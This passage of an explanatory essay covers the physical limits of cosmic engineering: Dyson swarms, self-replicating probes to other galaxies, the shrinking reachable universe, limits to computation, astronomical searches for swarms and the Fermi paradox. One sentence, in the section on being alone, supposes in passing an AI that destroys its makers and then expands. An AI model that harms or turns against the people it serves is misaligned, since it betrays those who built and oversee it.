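Builders who knew this would choose orbits that never cross. But the pull of planets and the pressure of sunlight would gradually shift the orbits, and Lacki finds that they could begin to cross within some millions of years. A civilisation that could build a swarm could presumably also steer it, but the swarm would last only as long as the steering continued.

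### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg propose using the swarm to launch self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Tipler described the same kind of probe, and the idea goes back to von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves.

The replicator is the lightest part of the probe that has to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg consider masses between two extremes. An engineer's design from 1980, based on conservative technology, weighed 500 tonnes and would have taken 500 years to copy itself. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms.

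Electromagnetic guns near the Sun would launch the probe, so it would need a rocket only to stop. The rocket equation, adjusted for speeds near that of light, is

*v*/*c* = tanh[*u* × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *v* is the change in speed, *c* the speed of light, *u* the speed of the exhaust as a share of *c*, *m*<sub>0</sub> the mass with fuel and *m*<sub>1</sub> the mass without it. With nuclear fission, *u* is at best about 0.04. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes about 31 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. Faster probes need better rockets.

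| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in range | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 760 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The last column assumes that a complete swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and that half of this reaches the probes. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, so they would suit only the most distant galaxies. With 500-tonne replicators, the times range from about 750 to 11,400 years. These times are short compared with the journeys, but long for one society to sustain the effort.

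In earlier proposals, settlers hop from star to star and each colony launches the next. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead send probes directly to every galaxy, since a longer trip between galaxies takes more time but hardly more energy. Two or three generations of copies would then be enough to reach nearly every star in range. With so few generations, copying errors would have little chance to build up, which partly answers the worry that they would change what the probes do.

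### The weakest assumptions

Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their plan. A small change in either can have an enormous effect, because both enter the calculation as exponents.

If the fission fuel yielded half as much useful energy, the probe would need a starting mass of nearly 10,000 tonnes instead of 31. Magnetic sails, which would brake by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, might make most of the fuel unnecessary, but nobody has tested one at close to these speeds.

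At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe could survive no more than that. They estimate that about one probe in 31 would reach the most distant galaxies, so they allow 40 for each galaxy. The number required rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, each of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes. By the same formula, galaxies a tenth as far away would need only about 31 each, even with the extra dust.

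| What the plan requires | The nearest thing people have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that copy themselves | Bred and engineered living cells; built robots with the help of robots | A machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock |
| Industry in space | Brought back samples from the Moon and asteroids | Solar collectors made from material mined off the Earth |
| Energy beamed through space | Detected a faint beam on Earth from a Caltech experiment in orbit in 2023 | Useful amounts of energy |
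| Launch at half light speed or more | Flown a spacecraft past the Sun at 0.06% of light speed | Any solid object at even 1% |
| Braking by fission rocket | Run fission rockets on the ground, with exhaust at about 8 km a second | Exhaust at about 12,000 km a second |
| Survival for billions of years | Kept the Voyager spacecraft working for more than 45 years | Any machine that repairs itself indefinitely |

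Life demonstrates the first requirement better than any machine does. Cells have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, so physics allows compact, reliable replicators. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and the living world around it supplies much of what it needs, while a probe would have to start from bare rock.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the plan is robust because most steps have alternatives. If dust is a problem, the builders could use better shields or slower probes. The argument is persuasive for the swarm and the launch system but less so for self-replication, because the swarm and everything a probe does after it arrives depend on it.

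### The shrinking reachable universe

Even a perfect probe could reach only part of the universe, because the expansion of space is accelerating and distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything to reach them. Gravity holds our own galaxy and its neighbours together, but the distances between such groups keep growing.

Ord says that distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from now on, a beam of light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, measured in today's distances. In the next 12 billion years it would cover half as much, because every distance would have doubled, then a quarter as much, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years, however long the light travelled. The expansion is currently slightly faster than this, so Ord's exact figure is lower, at 16.5 billion.

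He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. About three of them become unreachable every year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
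| 150 billion years | Everything outside our own group of 55 galaxies |

Ord argues against hurrying, even though each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach. That loss is only one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so waiting would be worthwhile if it made the project even slightly safer or the probes slightly faster.

Speed makes a much larger difference than an early start. A probe that kept to half the speed of light could go half as far as light and so reach an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth. A coasting probe would reach even less, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe that starts at half the speed of light coasts only about 4 billion light-years, about half as far as it would get if it kept stopping to refuel and speed up again.

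Their total of 4.1 billion galaxies is much lower than Ord's 20 billion, mainly because it is based on an estimate from *A Map of the Universe* that includes only bright galaxies, while Ord's includes many smaller ones.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained energy that drives the expansion's acceleration, keeps a constant density. The DESI survey found hints that it is weakening. If so, our descendants may be able to reach more galaxies. But Ord shows that a little weakening would not remove the limit, because the number of reachable galaxies stays finite unless the acceleration eventually stops. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms within a finite time.

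### How much computing is possible?

A civilisation short of matter might try to do more with what it had. The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system needs energy to change from one distinct state to another, and the more energy it has, the faster it can change. The maximum number of steps per second is

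2*E*/π*ħ*,

where *E* is the energy and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule seconds. If the whole kilogram were available as energy, by *E* = *mc*², the limit would be about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> steps a second. A leading AI chip does something like 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

Lloyd stresses that computers may never reach the limit. One that did would have converted all its matter into energy. Its contents would be more like a nuclear explosion than a machine, and would somehow have to be confined to a volume of one litre.

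Heat sets a much tighter limit on ordinary computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, the Sun's entire output could power about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second. If every step of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer erased a bit, the computer would need the power of about 4,000 Suns. Reversible computing, in which the machine can run each step backwards, avoids most of this heat. But a finite memory that keeps taking in new information eventually has to erase something, and that still releases heat.

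Since erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might be able to compute more by waiting. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. Ord notes that in 500 billion years it would be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could erase about a trillion times as many bits. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed this in 2019, arguing that there is little reason to wait. A computer, they said, can transfer its disorder to other matter that is still fairly ordered instead of to the background radiation, and can do so at the same rate now as later.

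The amount of energy a civilisation could use is less certain than the Kardashev scale suggests, and could be much higher or lower. Stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass, so a civilisation that fed its star to a black hole could get far more energy than one that only collected starlight. But about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which we don't know how to use, or gas spread thinly between galaxies.

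### Dyson's plan for thinking for ever

In 1979 Dyson argued that life could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. It would have to live more slowly as the universe cooled. Suppose a society has a million thoughts at its present temperature, then halves its temperature. Each thought now takes twice as long but uses half as much energy. It has another million thoughts, halves its temperature again, and continues in this way. The energy for each million is half of what the last million took:

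1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as ours could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours. Each million thoughts would take twice as long as the previous million and use half the energy, so the society would need unlimited time but only twice the energy of its first million thoughts. Tipler's computers, by contrast, would speed up without limit before the universe's final collapse.

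He himself recognized that a very cold object radiates too weakly to get rid of its waste heat fast enough, even when it thinks slowly. He therefore proposed that the society hibernate for longer and longer periods and cool down between bursts of thought.

Dyson wrote before the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman showed that an accelerating universe has a horizon that emits extremely faint radiation, which keeps the temperature from dropping below a minimum. Ord puts this minimum at about 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. Once a society cools to this temperature, the energy needed for each thought stops falling, and any finite supply of energy runs out. The horizon also prevents the society from gathering ever more material from farther away.

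In the example, the society would reach that floor after about 100 halvings. If it then had as much energy left as its first million thoughts had used, it could have about 10<sup>30</sup> more batches of a million thoughts. That number is finite, but the limit is unlikely to matter soon. Krauss and Starkman said their constraints may be of more philosophical than practical interest, because stars will die and matter may decay long before then.

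They also claimed that endless life is implausible in any universe, even one whose expansion is not accelerating. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson replied that his argument still holds if living things work like analogue computers, whose quantities vary smoothly, rather than digital ones. But he accepted that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, so the dispute over digital life matters only if dark energy fades.

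A few years later, Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, extended the argument to all future computing. Any civilisation can process only a finite amount of information, because it can reach only a finite amount of energy and loses some of that in collecting it. They put the limit at roughly 10<sup>120</sup> bits. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow by about that factor in 600 years, so Moore's law can't last longer than that with any technology. A civilisation whose computing grew more slowly could take much longer to reach the limit.

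### Forbidden, untried and unknown

The firmest limits come from the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics. Energy use can't keep growing by 2 or 3 per cent a year for another 2,000 years, and no planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants used energy on the scale of a star's output. Other limits are firm only if dark energy stays constant. These include the edge of the reachable universe, the total amount of computing possible, and the failure of Dyson's plan for life to continue forever.

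Much of what Armstrong and Sandberg describe breaks no known physical law, but nobody has tried it. A partial swarm of solar collectors would need more collectors and more automation than we have, but no new principle. It is far more doubtful that a probe could be stopped from half the speed of light or kept working for billions of years. Spreading through one galaxy requires neither, since probes travelling at 1 per cent of light speed could cross ours in about ten million years. The physical case for rearranging one galaxy is therefore much stronger than the case for reaching billions of them.

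Some proposals depend on physics that nobody yet understands. The wormholes that Kurzweil hoped for would need a kind of matter that may not exist in any usable form. We don't know whether anyone could extract energy from dark energy, whose total grows as space expands, or use dark matter for anything. We also don't know whether ordinary matter lasts for ever. Physicists have monitored huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which means that protons survive for at least 10<sup>34</sup> years on average, long enough to rebuild a galaxy.

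## What astronomers have found when looking for engineering in space

If intelligence usually eventually rearranges stars, other civilisations may already have done so, and astronomers should be able to see the results. Dyson wrote his 1960 paper on swarms partly to propose such a search. Astronomers have since searched millions of stars and millions of galaxies without confirming a case.

### How to spot a swarm

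Astronomers can look for the heat that a swarm has to give off. The Sun shines most strongly at a wavelength of about half a micrometre, whereas a swarm at room temperature would glow most strongly at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. If such a swarm covered a tenth of a star like the Sun, the star would look 10 per cent dimmer in visible light but about 60 times brighter at 12 micrometres. This method doesn't require the builders to send us a signal, and according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, any design would give off waste heat.

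The main difficulty is that dust, like a swarm, absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) note in *Project Hephaistos* that their model of a partial swarm is identical to a standard model of a thin dust disc. Extra infrared light therefore can't prove that a swarm exists, though a lack of it can rule out a large, warm one.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

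Many of the searches use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared in 2010. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used these data to look for civilisations that had taken over a galaxy. About 100,000 galaxies were close enough to appear as more than points in the WISE images. To avoid ruling out aliens too readily, the team assumed that each galaxy had little dust of its own, so that any extra infrared light could be waste heat.

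No galaxy could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty could be turning more than half of it into waste heat, but these are presumably natural galaxies full of dust and newly forming stars. The limit is looser for a civilisation with an energy source other than starlight, which could be using up to 5.7 times as much energy as its galaxy's stars give off.

The survey therefore ruled out only civilisations that used nearly all of their galaxy's starlight. To look for ones that used less, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in a later paper from the same Ĝ search, studied 129 nearby galaxies in much more detail. They used measurements in 24 wavelength bands to work out how much light came from stars, dust, the central black hole and a possible swarm. Fitting the whole spectrum at once helps because a swarm should dim the starlight by as much as it adds to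 the infrared. When they added artificial swarms to the data, they could detect ones that used as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight, at least in galaxies where few stars are forming. The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm.

Curtis and colleagues conclude from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight. The small sample prevents a lower limit. If 2.3 per cent of galaxies had such swarms and the method never missed one, a sample of 129 galaxies would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing none.

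Another 2026 study, by Huang and colleagues, reports that swarms in about 20,000 galaxies capture less than 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight, depending on the swarms' temperature. Curtis and colleagues object that it assumes a typical stellar brightness instead of measuring each galaxy's own. The study also leaves out the galaxies whose infrared light is hardest to interpret.

### Seven suspicious stars

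Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for swarms around individual stars. In 2024 Suazo and colleagues started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of them at both of its longest wavelengths, and 11,243 of those resembled a model of a star with a swarm. The team then removed stars in dusty nebulae, stars that looked young and stars with weak infrared signals, which left 368. They inspected the images and found that 328 of these were blends of the star with something else. Seven candidates remained, all of them red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. Their infrared light would fit swarms that capture between 3 and 16 per cent of the starlight.

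Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found nothing else unusual about the seven stars. The ones they examined with a spectrograph showed no sign of being young, so youth didn't offer a natural explanation for a lot of dust. But at 12 micrometres, WISE can't separate objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so the infrared light could have come from galaxies far behind the stars.

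In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the Dyson sphere candidates, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, most of the light came from the galaxies, with one star supplying about 2 per cent and the other about 10 per cent. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked older images to see whether the infrared light was centred on the star.

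| Candidate | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|
| A | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B | Strong evidence of a background source, which also emits radio waves |
| C | Strong evidence of a background source, 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | Webb found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | Webb found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | Weak evidence of a background source |
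| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

Candidate D had shown no obvious contamination in the older images, so weaker evidence against A and F doesn't make them promising.

Suazo and colleagues had argued that chance alignments could explain only a minority of their candidates. They estimated that a star has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy, and applied this only to the stars that WISE had detected at its longest wavelengths, which gives just a few cases. But WISE detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added infrared light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other steps in the search would have removed many of them, but faint, dusty galaxies could well explain all seven candidates.

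The search doesn't rule out swarms around the other stars. The team discarded nearly 4,800 stars because their infrared signals were too weak to trust, and one of those stars could have a real swarm. An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars found that at most about 1 in 100,000 has a swarm of the kinds easiest to detect. That limit would still allow a million such swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

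### Why has nobody arrived?

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart drew a much stronger conclusion from the fact that there are no aliens on Earth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If other spacefaring civilisations had arisen in our galaxy, some would have started long before us.
2. At least one of them would have tried to settle the whole galaxy.
3. Settling it takes far less time than the galaxy has existed.
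4. So they would be here by now, and since they aren't, no such civilisation has arisen.

Hart calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, or twice that with stops. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Tipler reached the same conclusion in 1980 for self-copying probes, which he thought could explore the galaxy within 300 million years even with slow rockets. The third step is therefore hard to dispute unless travel between stars is impossible. Griffith and colleagues add that Hart's reasoning applies to every galaxy, so each should either be full of spacefaring life or have none.

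The second step is less secure, because a few determined expansionists would be enough only if nobody stopped them before they left. The observation in the fourth step is also limited. Nobody has searched the asteroids for a dormant probe a metre across, so we can be much more confident that no one has settled the Earth than that nothing has ever visited the solar system.

### Perhaps there is nobody else

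People often find the silence puzzling because the galaxy has so many stars. The standard estimate of the number of civilisations multiplies several factors, such as the chance that a planet is habitable and the chance that life begins on it. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

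In their illustration, there are 100 billion stars and nine such factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average value of 0.1 for each factor, we expect

10<sup>11</sup> × 0.1<sup>9</sup> = 100 civilisations,

and an empty galaxy seems all but impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for the many empty ones.

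"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for our galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. These estimates use ranges that reflect current science and take into account that we have seen no one else. They depend heavily on how unlikely life might be to begin, which nobody knows. If we found life on Mars with a separate origin, the chance that we are alone would fall considerably.

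If they are right, the silence is no reason to think that civilisations usually destroy themselves or lose interest in expanding. AI that destroyed its makers would be a poor explanation of the silence in any case, because the AI could still expand.

### Perhaps we couldn't see them yet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three colleagues, describes a universe with many expanding civilisations that we can't see. These "loud" civilisations spread at high speed, visibly change whatever they reach and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so we could only have evolved somewhere they hadn't yet reached.

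Suppose a civilisation starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light. We would see nothing for a billion years, until its first light reached us, and its first ships would arrive only 110 million years later. If it expanded at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) Seeing no such civilisation is therefore much better evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion.

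Hanson and his colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. But they inferred the civilisations' high expansion speed partly from the fact that we see nobody, so the empty sky can't also be evidence for the model. Such high speeds are also among the most doubtful parts of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies. The main evidence for the model is that we seem to have appeared early, given that small stars will shine for trillions of years. Hanson and his colleagues think loud civilisations will fill the universe long before those stars burn out, which leaves later species no room to evolve. But if planets around small stars are poor places for life, we are much less early than we seem.

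### Small or cold civilisations

Civilisations might also exist nearby and stay small. None of these surveys would detect one that used as little energy as we do. Curtis and colleagues could detect a civilisation that used 4 to 5 per cent of its galaxy's light, but not one that used 1 per cent, which in a galaxy like ours is equivalent to enclosing about a billion average stars. They also describe Lacki's argument that dim stars would make better power supplies because they are more numerous and last much longer. Since bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, a civilisation could enclose most of the stars and still leave most of the light visible.

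A civilisation couldn't hide just by using energy efficiently, because that energy would still end up as heat, but it might hide by running cold. A swarm at 30 degrees above absolute zero would glow at about 100 micrometres, well beyond WISE's range. At a tenth of room temperature, though, it would need 10,000 times the surface area to shed the same power. The best possible engine could then turn about 99.5 per cent of sunlight into useful work instead of 95 per cent, and erasing a bit of information would take a tenth of the energy. This might suit a civilisation that had far more material than energy, but for most purposes the gain looks too small to justify the extra area.

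Lacki searched among roughly three million galaxies for the extreme case, a whole galaxy hidden behind a screen barely warmer than the background radiation of space, and found none. Astronomers have searched much less thoroughly for screens with temperatures between that extreme and about 100 degrees above absolute zero.

### How much should an empty sky change our minds?

Suppose someone considers three views of what technological civilisations do, and gives them these probabilities:

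- **Usually (40 per cent):** half of them come to capture a quarter of their galaxy's starlight.
- **Rarely (40 per cent):** one in a billion does.
- **Never (20 per cent):** some unknown obstacle stops them all.

This person also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that civilisations are common, with one for every ten galaxies, and an equal chance that they are rare, with one for every billion. All these numbers are invented for the example.

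Astronomers now search 129 galaxies, using a method that detects nine in ten of these swarms, and find nothing. If civilisations are common and usually expand, 4.5 per cent of galaxies should have a detectable swarm, and the chance of finding none is

0.955<sup>129</sup> ≈ 0.003.

In every other case, the chance of finding none is almost 1. The "usually" view therefore gave the result a probability of about 0.5, the average of 0.003 and 1, while the other two views gave it about 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "usually" becomes

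(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.25.

The table repeats the calculation for different starting opinions about how common civilisations are. "Possible" combines "usually" and "rarely".

| Chance that civilisations are common | "Usually", 40% before the search | "Possible", 80% before the search |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 38% | 79% |

The search counts very strongly against "usually" if we are sure that civilisations are common, but makes little difference if we think they are probably rare. In the middle row, searching a million galaxies would still leave "usually" at 25 per cent, because there may be no civilisations to build anything. To learn more, we would need to find out how often life and intelligence arise. If Hanson and his colleagues are right about fast expansion, the search should lower "usually" even less, because observers like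 us would mostly exist where the expanding civilisations were not yet visible.

Finding nothing lowers the probability that such engineering is possible much less than the probability that it is common, because a search would be expected to find nothing whether it happens rarely or never. A confirmed swarm would show that it is possible, but finding none may only mean that nobody was there to build one. Earth went more than four billion years without anything on it putting a satellite into orbit, and that did not show that satellites were impossible, since one was launched in 1957.
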